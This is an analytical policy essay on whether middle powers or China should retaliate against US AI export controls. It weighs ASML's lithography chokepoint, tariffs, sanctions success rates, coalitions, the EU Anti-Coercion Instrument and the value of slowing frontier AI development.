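ASML's *Financial performance* reports 2025 sales of €32.7 billion and net income of €9.6 billion. Both are growing fast. 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a forecast of €44–45 billion for the full year.

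ASML makes almost all of its sales outside Europe. According to its *Tax Report 2025*, customers in Asia accounted for €28.1 billion in 2025, American customers for €4.1 billion, and customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for €0.5 billion. The American figure understates how much American AI developers depend on ASML's machines, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips they use. Stopping sales only to the United States would put about an eighth of ASML's revenue at risk but do little to slow AI development. To slow it much, the Netherlands would have to cut off chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which would cost far more and punish countries that had no part in the dispute.

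The cost also depends on whether another buyer wants the machine. ASML's customers expect chip supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028, and some are already discussing orders for 2030. A machine withheld from an American factory would probably go to the next customer in the queue, so a narrow ban would cost ASML little for now.

A broad ban would leave ASML with unsold machines. If the company lost €10 billion of sales in a year, it would lose €5.75 billion of gross profit at its latest gross margin of 57.5 percent. If half of the remaining €4.25 billion is income that European workers and suppliers can't replace, Europe's total loss would be close to €8 billion.

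ASML buys about 80 percent of its bill of materials from outside companies and has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, puts ASML's spending on suppliers at €16 billion in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. That was more than half of ASML's sales that year. Germany would share the losses, since the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines.

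Retaliation would also hurt investment. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028. Factories built to serve the whole world would be worth much less if the Dutch government closed off part of the market, and customers would have a reason to fund research into alternatives.

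### ASML's American parts and Chinese customers

ASML also can't build its machines without the United States. It makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced type, under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer develops and builds their light sources in San Diego, and another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose. Dylan concludes that stopping EUV deliveries would mean "mutually assured destruction at best".

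If the US government blocked the light sources, ASML could not make machines for any customer. New machines brought in about three quarters of its sales in 2025, so at the 2026 sales level a six-month halt would affect roughly €17 billion of sales and nearly €10 billion of gross profit. Even a 10 percent chance of that adds almost €1 billion to K. A later section discusses how likely such a block is.

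American parts also give the US government legal power over finished machines through the foreign direct product rule. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes a bill that would extend the rule to any machine with a single American component if the Netherlands and Japan didn't match US controls within 150 days. Casteels argues that the Netherlands has far fewer alternatives to American markets and parts than the United States has to Dutch consent.

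China was the obvious alternative market. It can't buy EUV machines, but it has bought many immersion machines, an older type that projects light through a layer of water. According to Dylan, China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024. ASML's sales to China that year totaled nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

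Those shares are a poor guide to normal demand, because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling before the rules tightened. In October 2025 ASML warned that its sales to China would fall significantly in 2026, according to Investing.com's *ASML beats Q3 booking estimates, cautions on weaker China demand* (2025). The AI boom elsewhere has more than offset that fall, but it makes ASML more dependent on chipmakers that supply American companies.

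The Dutch government could retaliate by allowing more sales to China instead of withholding machines. ASML would then gain sales, at least until the United States used its control over the machines' parts.

ASML's chokepoint seems to be weakening slowly. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) that Chinese lithography companies have made no significant progress. He has an interest in reassuring investors, and heise's *Lithography systems* describes gradual progress in China. Canon has spent years on a rival method that stamps patterns onto silicon, but its stamps still wear out. The United States would probably need many years to replace ASML, although it already has the light sources and some of the original research.

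The country that imposes export controls faces the same risk. Former US officials told Dylan they had worried that using the foreign direct product rule against the Netherlands would lead allies to redesign their products without American parts.

### Tariffs and import limits on AI goods

A country that has no chokepoint can still tax or limit imports of AI chips, computing or model access. Who pays depends largely on whether the foreign seller lowers its price. Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while other customers are waiting for its chips. A model developer may have more reason, because it has already paid for training and earns money on each extra user as long as the price exceeds the cost of running the model.

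Suppose companies in a middle power buy 100 million units of an AI service each year at $100 a unit. Each $1 price increase reduces their purchases by 1 million units, and no domestic company offers a substitute. The table compares a $20 tariff with an import limit and a ban.

| Measure | Price to buyers | Units bought | Buyers' loss | Tariff revenue | Net result for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
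| Tariff, seller keeps its price | $120 | 80 million | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Tariff, seller absorbs half | $110 | 90 million | $0.95 billion | $1.8 billion | +$0.85 billion |
| Import limit of 80 million units | $120 | 80 million | $1.8 billion | None | −$1.8 billion |
| Complete ban | None for sale | 0 | $5 billion | None | −$5 billion |

Under the tariff in the first row, buyers pay an extra $1.6 billion for the units they still buy and lose $0.2 billion of benefit from the units they give up. The government collects the $1.6 billion, so the country as a whole loses only $0.2 billion, though the companies that use AI lose much more. Under the import limit, the foreign seller gets the $1.6 billion by charging a higher price, so the limit costs the country nine times as much as the tariff for the same reduction in imports. The limit may not even hurt the seller,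 because the higher price can make up for selling fewer units.

Evidence from ordinary trade suggests that sellers often absorb little of a tariff. Alfaro and colleagues cite several studies that found US tariffs had harmful effects on American prices and welfare. They also cite Barattieri and Cacciatore, who found that trade barriers raise costs and destroy jobs at companies that use the protected goods. These studies cover trade in goods, so they are a better guide to chips than to access to AI models.

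The companies that buy AI goods can also lose customers. If chips make up half of a data centre's costs, a 25 percent tariff on them raises its total costs by 12.5 percent. A data centre across the border doesn't pay the tariff, so it can charge less.

Restricting chip imports in retaliation does more harm at home when the export control has already made chips scarce. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad needs the H200s it can still import even more. If China limited those imports in response, it would take away the developer's best replacement. A country can spare its AI users by instead taxing American goods that have close substitutes.

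Import limits can help domestic suppliers grow. Alfaro and colleagues cite Juhász's finding that mechanised cotton spinning increased in French regions more exposed to the blockade of British trade during the Napoleonic Wars. Limits on foreign AI models might help European developers in a similar way, but limits on chip imports would leave those developers short of the equipment they need.

### Putting a price on lost leverage

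To include lost leverage in the break-even formula, a government needs to estimate what its chokepoint is worth each year and how much sooner retaliation will end it. Suppose the chokepoint yields $2 billion a year in income and bargaining value and would last another 15 years without retaliation. If retaliation leads buyers to find substitutes and the chokepoint lasts only eight years, the country loses seven years of value, or $14 billion before discounting.

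Those losses fall in years 9 to 15, so discounting reduces them substantially. Their present value is $11.4 billion at a discount rate of 1.7 percent, $9.8 billion at 3 percent and $6.3 billion at 7 percent.

In the earlier example without side benefits, K was 5, C was 10, V was 30 and the break-even probability was 37.5 percent. Adding the $9.8 billion in lost leverage to K raises the break-even probability to about 62 percent. A government that left out this loss could therefore retaliate with a 50 percent chance of success and lose money on average.

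If the other side concedes quickly, the country might keep some of its leverage, because some buyers would stop looking for substitutes. If a concession halves the country's loss, the break-even probability is about 55 percent.

The drop from 15 years to eight may be too steep for some chokepoints. China continued to dominate rare earth processing for more than 15 years after the 2010 restrictions, despite the patents. For gallium or graphite, where fewer studies exist, a government would have to ask its own industry how long buyers need to switch suppliers.

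The calculation should also leave out substitution that would happen anyway. If buyers were already investing in alternatives and the chokepoint had only 10 years left, retaliation that shortened its life to 8 years would cost two years of value, worth about $3 billion today. The break-even probability would be 45 percent. A country loses less by using a chokepoint near the end of its life, provided buyers still need it badly enough for a cutoff to hurt them.

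## Whether the other side gives way or escalates

In the running example, retaliation is worth its cost only if the chance of a concession, p, is above 37.5 percent, or about 62 percent if the country counts the leverage it uses up. Few retaliating countries can be confident of odds that high. China got the United States to suspend a rule about a month old in 2025, but the Netherlands got very little despite having ASML.

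### When a target complies

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a dominant country that makes take-it-or-leave-it demands on foreign firms and governments. A target accepts only if

V(comply) ≥ V(refuse)

where V is the value of the target's position after each choice. In the main version of the model, a target that refuses simply carries on as before. An extension lets the dominant country cut off a target that refuses, which fits retaliation better. If complying costs the target X, and refusing costs it relationships worth L, the condition becomes

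X ≤ L

In an export-control dispute, the retaliating country makes the demand, and the country that imposed the control is the target. X is what the target government thinks it would lose by lifting the control, including security and political standing, and L is the damage it expects from the retaliation.

A joint threat is a threat to end several relationships if the target misbehaves in any one of them. In the main version of the model, such threats work by making the target's promises believable. Suppose a firm buys on credit from two suppliers. It could keep 10 by not paying the first, but would lose future business worth only 8, so that supplier won't deliver. It could keep 6 by not paying the second, but would lose future business worth 12. If both suppliers drop any customer that cheats either of them, the firm can gain at most 16 by cheating and would lose 20, so both can safely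 deliver. This makes the firm better off, so the dominant country can ask for something in return, such as dropping a rival's technology. Clayton and colleagues prove that the dominant country can't do better than to join all its threats.

In the cut-off version, a joint threat raises L by an amount that depends on whether the goods can replace each other. Losing two suppliers of the same magnet costs far more than twice as much as losing one, because each could have covered for the other. If the threat instead covers two metals that go into the same chips, such as gallium and germanium, losing both costs less than the sum of losing each alone.

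Whether a government gives way also depends on how its public would view it. In the bargaining model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, the threatened country has a political advantage whose size depends on the strength of the norm against yielding to coercion. In AI disputes, both governments can claim that advantage. China can describe its mineral controls as a defence against American chip rules, while American voters may see only a foreign government threatening their car factories.

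### From a condition to a probability

In the model everyone knows X and L, so the dominant country never makes a demand that the target will refuse. Real governments have to guess these values, and p is the chance that X is below L. Suppose the retaliating country thinks X is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 120. If its measure does damage worth L = 50, p is 30 percent. Adding a threat that raises L to 70 increases p to 50 percent.

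The target must also believe that complying will end the pressure. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello 2025) argues that sanctions work only if the side imposing them can inflict costs while bearing its own, control the target's alternatives, and credibly commit to lifting the sanctions. If the target sees a 20 percent chance that the damage will continue after it concedes, conceding saves it only 40 of the 50 on average, and p in the example falls from 30 to 20 percent.

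*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough starting point, using a database of 1,412 sanctions threatened or imposed from 1945 to 2005. The senders succeeded in 27 percent of cases on a strict definition, and in 40 percent if negotiated settlements count. In the running example, if 27 percent of attempts win the full V of 30, another 13 percent win a settlement worth 15, and the rest end with a running cost of 10, retaliation loses about 1 on average after subtracting the K of 5. If the 13 percent also end with the running cost instead of a settlement, it loses more than 4.

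For a country retaliating against the United States, even these rates are probably too high. The United States was among the senders in 48 percent of the cases, so the database mostly doesn't record weaker countries pushing back. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) compiles 45 decisions to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022 and estimates which side would lose a smaller share of its economic activity if the two stopped trading. The side that would lose less made 32 of the 36 decisions that opened a dispute, but only 3 of the 9 retaliations. The data don't include who won, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for retaliation.

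Several features of a dispute justify moving the estimate up or down:

- Walentek and colleagues found that success rises with the expected economic cost to the target.
- Earlier research that they review found lower success on security matters, which is bad news for anyone trying to reverse a chip control.
- The same research found that demands covering many issues, and a record of empty threats, reduce success, while acting together with other countries increases it.
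- Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries had close alliance ties, and when the sender was a democracy. A European threat against the United States may therefore have better odds than the measure itself.

No one has estimated how large these adjustments should be for AI export controls. Cutting the base rate by a third because the dispute is about security would give 18 to 27 percent. That range is a guess, but it is probably more useful than 50 percent.

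### What China won in 2025

China's rare earth controls are the best evidence that retaliation can work. The Straits Times credits them with helping to make the United States back down. China's gains are easier to judge alongside what it gave up.

| Agreement | The United States gave | China gave | China's gain over its position before the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An end to its new controls on chip design software and ethane, restored licences, and licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 | Licences for rare earth exports | H20 sales. The other terms undid American answers to China's own export halt |
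| Busan, October 2025 | Suspension of the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | A one-year suspension of its October rare earth controls | None beyond a return to the rules of mid-September |

Both agreements also dealt with tariffs, so neither was a simple exchange of one export control for another.

The Busan agreement is the clearer case of retaliation winning a concession. The United States suspended its rule when it was about a month old, within about three weeks of China's October controls. Governments seldom suspend a new security rule that fast, and China suspended its controls as part of the same deal. Retaliation very probably caused the American concession, although the wish for a wider trade truce must have made it easier. Some American officials may also have valued the rule partly as something to trade away.

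The case is weaker for the H20, because Nvidia was lobbying for the same concession. Nvidia later won permission to apply to sell the better H200 during the truce, when China had already suspended its most severe controls.

The United States kept its main chip controls of 2022 to 2024 through both agreements. For a country estimating p, the experience of 2025 therefore suggests that the odds are good of reversing a recent rule that the other government hasn't yet built a policy around, but it provides little evidence about reversing a control that has lasted for years. That experience also didn't stop the United States from issuing the remote-computing rule in November 2026.

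One success shouldn't change the estimate much. If a government treats the 40 percent base rate as the record of ten comparable disputes, one more success raises it to 5 in 11, or 45 percent. To justify a much higher estimate, the government has to argue that its own position is more like China's than like those in the other ten disputes.

### Why ASML gave the Dutch so little leverage

The Netherlands also seemed likely to have leverage. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed it to restrict sales of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. Dylan interviewed senior former officials of both governments about the negotiations and coded their answers. He chose the case because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope to have, so if the Netherlands had no leverage, other middle powers probably wouldn't either.

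The Dutch appear to have gained something. The United States restricted its own equipment makers before asking allies to follow, which Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called a "down payment". After the two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, ASML could keep shipping its better immersion machines to China for another year. It reportedly sent 21 machines in October 2023 and 16 in November.

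The interviews are evidence against this. The Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences for the most advanced of these machines soon after American officials learned how many were going to China. The United States also wouldn't have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hurt Chinese chip production.

American officials had a stronger tool all along, the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". When asked why they hadn't used it sooner, they mostly cited the value of alliances, and none mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

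The Dutch government never made such a threat, so the former officials' accounts can't show how they would have responded to one. Dylan doesn't give the number of interviewees in this preview of a longer paper, and former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies. They also served under President Biden, who had promised to repair alliances. A government that cares less about alliances would have less reason to hold back, but it might also take a blunt threat more seriously.

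Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same field or in others, for long enough to matter.

The Netherlands met only the first condition, because ASML needed American parts and the country relied on the United States for its security. China came much closer to meeting all three in 2025. Its rare earth exports were worth little compared with the factories that needed them, and it kept its measures in place after the United States responded with new controls.

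The Dutch also had some reason to doubt that giving way would end the pressure. In 2018, at American urging, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. According to Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist quoted in ioplus' *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, part of the understanding was that ASML could keep selling older machines. Four years later the United States asked for limits on those too.

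### Why China held back in November 2026

After the remote-computing rule, China threatened countermeasures and then extended its pause on the mineral ban. This behavior has at least four explanations, which lead to different predictions about what China will do next.

China may be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, told The Straits Times that China's response would depend on how much the rule harmed Chinese interests, especially companies. He also said Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices", which could allow it to treat the rule as the work of one agency rather than the president.

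China may also be protecting the truce, which still gives it tariff relief. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought China was keeping the AI dispute separate so that the rest of the agreement would survive.

Xi also has domestic political reasons to want calm. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, and he is already occupied with purges at the top of the party.

Finally, China may expect to do better by dealing with Trump directly. Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, had just returned as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump lobbied for it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, said China had probably planned the extension before that, but may have announced it several days early as a message to Trump. Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. There is no evidence that these events were connected.

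China seems most likely to have extended the pause to protect the truce, though the other explanations could all be partly true. The length of the extension is weak evidence for this. The pause ends on 27 January, soon after the truce's other main terms expire on 10 January. If China had mainly wanted to see how BIS treats data centres that already serve Chinese customers, a pause into March would have made more sense, because those data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

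Failing to carry out a public threat makes the next one less believable, but China carried out enough threats in 2024 and 2025 that one delay probably does little harm to its credibility.

### What retaliation does to the best tariff

Models of tariff wars can show how retaliation changes a government's best policy. In *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism*, Pujolas and Rossbach (2026) used a model of world trade with 16 countries and regions, plus the rest of the world, to find the best single tariff rate for all American imports. A moderate tariff can raise a large country's income because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep some of their sales. Retaliatory tariffs push the large country's own exporters to cut their prices in the same way.

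| What the US government maximises | Best tariff, no retaliation | Best tariff if every partner matches it |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 15.7% | 5.6% |
| Tariff revenue | 38% | 32% |

Without retaliation, the income-maximising tariff leaves Americans $20.7 billion a year better off than they were under the tariffs of 2016. With equivalent retaliation, even the best rate leaves them $49 billion worse off. Retaliation reduces the maximum tariff revenue by only about a fifth, from about $516 billion to $417 billion. The prospect of retaliation should therefore strongly influence a government that cares about national income but have little effect on one that wants revenue.

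The main purpose of AI export controls is security, so retaliation may not get them lifted, even though they bring in no tariff revenue. If an American official thinks that keeping chips from Chinese developers is worth $100 billion, retaliation that costs $20 billion still leaves the policy with a net value of $80 billion. Pujolas and Rossbach found signs of such motives even in tariffs. They estimated which goals would make the actual tariffs of late 2025 a sensible choice, and found that these included a negative weight on Chinese welfare, as if the United States would accept some loss of its own to make China poorer. They caution that adjustment costs or political factors missing from the model could produce the same result.

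The fall in the income-maximising American tariff from 15.7 to 5.6 percent assumes that every trading partner matches the tariff. In practice few did, and by January 2026 actual retaliation was costing the United States only about $13 billion a year, according to the model. The average American tariff was then 19.5 percent, well above both rates.

The model also compares long-run outcomes and leaves out the bargaining that leads to them. Its idea that retaliation can change how strict a policy is without ending it is still relevant here. The November 2026 rule applies above a threshold of computing power, which the United States could raise just as it could lower a tariff. A retaliating country might have a better chance of winning a higher threshold than a full repeal.

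### The expected cost of counter-escalation

Counter-escalation is part of K, the upfront cost, because it can come before a concession as well as after a refusal, as it did in spring 2025. To estimate this part of K, a government can list the likely responses, multiply the cost of each by its probability, and add the results. The numbers below are invented and describe a middle power that withholds chipmaking equipment.

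| American response | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Matching tariffs | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Blocked parts or licences | 15% | 12 | 1.8 |
| Weaker security commitments | 5% | 60 | 3.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 6.0 |

Half of the expected cost comes from the least likely response, weaker security commitments. If the country also has 2 in other upfront costs, K is 8 and the break-even probability is 45 percent. Doubling the chance of weaker security commitments to 10 percent, and reducing the chance of no response by the same amount, raises K to 11 and the break-even probability to 52.5 percent. There is hardly any data on how likely weaker commitments are, so a careful estimate should show the result for several probabilities.

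Trade data are a better guide to how much each side could hurt the other. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate the short-run losses if two countries stopped nearly all trade with each other. In their estimates, the United States loses a smaller share of its economic activity than the other country in all 79 of its pairings.

| Country | Its own loss from a break with the United States | American loss |
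|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Germany | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Japan | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| South Korea | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Canada | 9.3% | 1.0% |

China's position is far less lopsided than that of the other economies compared here, which may help explain why it was able to escalate in 2025. The model divides each economy into only 50 industries, so it can't measure the leverage that comes from a single material such as dysprosium. By the model's measure, the United States was in the stronger position in 2025, but it still made concessions.

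In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) reviews 20 cases of American economic pressure for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She concludes that individual chokepoints matter less than the two countries' relative positions in the world economy. She also warns that too much pressure can harden a target's resolve, and recommends deciding in advance what would count as failure. Her cases are all American, but this advice seems even more useful to a weaker country, which is less able to bear the continuing economic cost of a measure that isn't working.

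A harsher measure often raises both p and K. Suppose a mild measure has a 25 percent chance of success and a K of 3, while a harsh one has a 45 percent chance and a K of 12. With V at 30 and S at −10, the mild measure loses 3 on average and the harsh one loses 4. The harsh measure does worse because its higher chance of success adds 8 on average, while the added risk raises K by 9.

### Pooling chokepoints

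A middle power that can't meet Dylan's conditions alone might meet them with others. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to frontier models. Judith Dada, writing in the Economist after the June 2026 order, supplied the list of chokepoints, which includes ASML's machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

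These assets differ widely in how concentrated their supply is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores markets in the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory, which has three suppliers, including the American company Micron, scores 4,174. Energy, data and talent aren't chokepoints in the same sense, because the United States has plenty of its own.

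Withholding both lithography machines and memory would do less damage than the two cutoffs added together, because an advanced AI chip needs both and losing either would eventually stop production. Pooling them still lets the coalition threaten to stop production if one member drops out. Withholding memory would also stop production sooner, since chipmakers can keep running the lithography machines they own but need new memory for every AI processor they build.

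Pooling helps more with counter-escalation. A full trade war with the whole group would cost the United States a good deal, so the threat of one is less believable. The American losses in the table for Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada add up to about 2 percent of American economic activity, slightly more than Germany or Japan would lose. The true figure is probably higher, because the United States couldn't replace German goods with Japanese ones if both countries stopped selling.

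The usual objection is that Washington would win members over one at a time with private offers. Suppose a joint demand is worth 30 in total to five members if it succeeds, but each expects to gain only 2 on average because it may fail. Washington offers one member a private exemption worth 3, and that member accepts. If the coalition needs all five, the United States has avoided a demand worth 30 by granting an exemption worth 3. The coalition could try to compensate members for staying, but no way of sharing the gains would keep all five in if each could get the same offer, because together they would gain 15 by leaving and only 10 by staying.

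Buying off everyone would itself be a large concession, though. Five exemptions worth 3 each would give the members half of what they had asked for. A small concession, such as exempting one member, is enough only when losing that member ruins the coalition, so a group whose threat still holds after a member leaves is much harder to break.

Pressure, like favours, can split a coalition. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's record, the stronger side retaliated three times. Each time, Russia targeted one or two smaller members of a coalition that had imposed sanctions on it, as when it cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria in 2022.

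guywj accepts that a coalition might fall apart this way. The reply is that the main alternative, a jointly funded frontier developer costing about $500 billion, would need the same political unity and could fail for the same reason. Trying the cheaper plan first would test that unity, and the members could reuse the coalition if they later decided to build a developer.

That is a good argument against starting with the developer, but a weaker one against doing nothing, because a failed coalition can also do harm. Washington may punish the members that stayed to the end, and would learn how easily it can divide the coalition. The plan looks best when several members already face the same demand. For example, the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress described in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, would extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to the Dutch company ASML and to Nikon and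 Canon of Japan. This gives the Dutch and Japanese governments a shared reason to resist.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a ready-made coalition of 27 members, but Casteels points out that treating ASML as European leverage assumes the EU can act as one on export controls. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, gives it a procedure for doing so:

1. The European Commission examines whether a foreign government is using coercion, normally within four months.
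2. The Council, where the member governments vote, decides whether to make a formal finding, normally within eight to ten weeks. This takes at least 15 members with 65 percent of the EU's population.
3. The EU asks the other government to stop, and can negotiate or seek mediation.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, subject to a vote in a committee of member-state officials. They can include tariffs, import and export restrictions, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts.

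Four governments can block a finding if they represent more than 35 percent of the population. Washington would therefore need to win over only a few members, as long as some were large.

The law's definition of coercion is another obstacle. It requires a foreign government to use or threaten a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The June 2026 order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's models but came with no demands on their governments, so it probably didn't qualify. Even if it had, the law's first two steps take about six months, and the order lasted nineteen days.

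American pressure over ASML fits the definition better, because the United States wanted the Netherlands to adopt specific export rules. Shortly before the law took effect, ioplus reported disagreement over whether the instrument would cover that case. A demand like the MATCH Act's proposed deadline for allies to match American controls would be a clearer example, as would import restrictions on a European country for tolerating evasion of the November 2026 rule.

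The EU has not yet used the instrument, and each serious dispute that passes without it gives other governments a reason to expect that the EU won't use it in the next one. Suppose American officials initially see a 50 percent chance that the EU is willing to act, and think a willing EU would act in half of all serious disputes. After three disputes without action, they should put the chance that it is willing at about 11 percent. Their estimate of the chance of action in the next dispute should fall from 25 percent to less than 6 percent.

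A deterrent may go unused because it works, and the EU may have judged correctly that some disputes weren't worth a trade war, so non-use isn't always a sign of weakness. Staying silent also does less damage than making a threat and dropping it. The EU could improve its credibility fairly easily by opening an examination, but if the Council then failed to find 15 votes, other governments would see how divided its members are.

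## Valuing lower risk from frontier AI development

Slower frontier AI development may benefit a country even if the country never regains access. The break-even formula counts this as R, the value of lower spillover risk while the measure stays in force. R is the hardest term to estimate. Depending on the assumptions, it can be negligible, larger than all the other terms combined, or negative.

### The spillover argument

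Frontier AI can harm people far from the companies that build it. Criminals could use a model to attack foreign hospitals, terrorists could use one to help make a pathogen, and a developer could lose control of a system. Many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. A country without frontier developers is exposed to these risks, but its parliament can't regulate American or Chinese training runs.

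Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a new model creates an expected loss of $100 billion worldwide, $20 billion of it in the developer's own country, and a $30 billion safeguard would remove the whole risk. The safeguard would give the world a net gain of $70 billion. But if the developer's government counts only losses to its own residents, it will reject the safeguard because it would pay $30 billion to save $20 billion. A foreign measure that slows the developer could in principle offset some of this neglect.

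Other countries also benefit from frontier AI through new medicines, cheaper software and better security tools, and a slowdown delays those benefits too. R should therefore equal the reduction in harm minus the value lost to the delay.

### Climate clubs and certified jurisdictions

The Yale economist William Nordhaus made a similar argument about greenhouse gases in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries in a club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Without the tariff, outsiders could benefit from the club's emission cuts while making none of their own. In Nordhaus's simulations, fairly low tariffs were enough to sustain a large club as long as the carbon price was moderate.

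Retaliation over AI resembles a climate club's tariff because both penalise a country that exports harm. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and governments can estimate emissions from fuel use. There is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Cutting emissions by a tonne also helps at least a little, whereas slowing one AI developer may give a less careful one an advantage. Club members pay the carbon price themselves, while a country without frontier developers makes no similar sacrifice.

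The two measures also end differently. An outsider can escape the club's tariff by adopting the carbon price. If a country retaliates to regain access, the United States can end the dispute by selling that country the model, which would not make the model safer.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, as having adequate AI rules. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those jurisdictions.

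In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) develops a similar plan for chips, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Only states with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. AI chips are easier to withhold than nuclear equipment because, as Belfield notes, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

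Both plans need a certifier that the parties trust, and none exists yet. A retaliating country that declared American rules inadequate would be judging its own dispute. Chip access is also a weak incentive for the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. Only countries that supply it with chipmaking tools or memory could use such a plan against it.

Under certification, every country also knows in advance what it must do to keep trading. A government that showed no concern about frontier AI until it lost access would have trouble presenting its ban as a safety rule. It could make the ban more like certification by naming the safety conditions for lifting it, but this would be a bigger demand and so less likely to succeed.

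### From fewer chips to later capabilities

A trade measure lowers risk only if it reduces the supply of chips or tools, the shortage delays dangerous capabilities, someone uses the extra time for safety or defence, and that work prevents harm.

Withholding chipmaking equipment takes time to affect the supply of chips. Chipmakers keep the machines they already own, so computing power still grows, but more slowly. New machines also take time to install, and the chips they make take time to reach data centres. The effect may come too late. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. An equipment ban that starts to reduce chip supply in 2028 would not reduce dangers that arrive in 2027.

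*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the best available model of how computing power affects AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while developers' computing power also grew exponentially.

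In the model, a longer time horizon comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. If companies keep dividing their computing between training and experiments in the same way, this leads to a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of computing power

Here c is a constant that can be estimated from past data. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can succeed at one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029.

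Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in size and computing power. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation in time horizon that remained after adjusting for model family and benchmark, or 95 percent after also correcting for how efficiently the developers had trained each model. They don't consider the test decisive, partly because it covers only two families.

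The same rule gives a rough estimate for retaliation. A measure that cuts the growth of computing power by 10 percent for a year puts developers 10 percent of a year behind, or 1.2 months. If they buy extra chips once the measure ends, they may recover some of that time. A measure that permanently lowers their computing power by 10 percent, but leaves its growth rate unchanged, delays them by about one month, because computing power has been doubling about as fast as the time horizon.

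These estimates assume that computing power, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. They no longer hold if AI systems can improve algorithms quickly without more chips. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a chip shortage might cause a much shorter delay than the rule implies.

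### What a training delay buys

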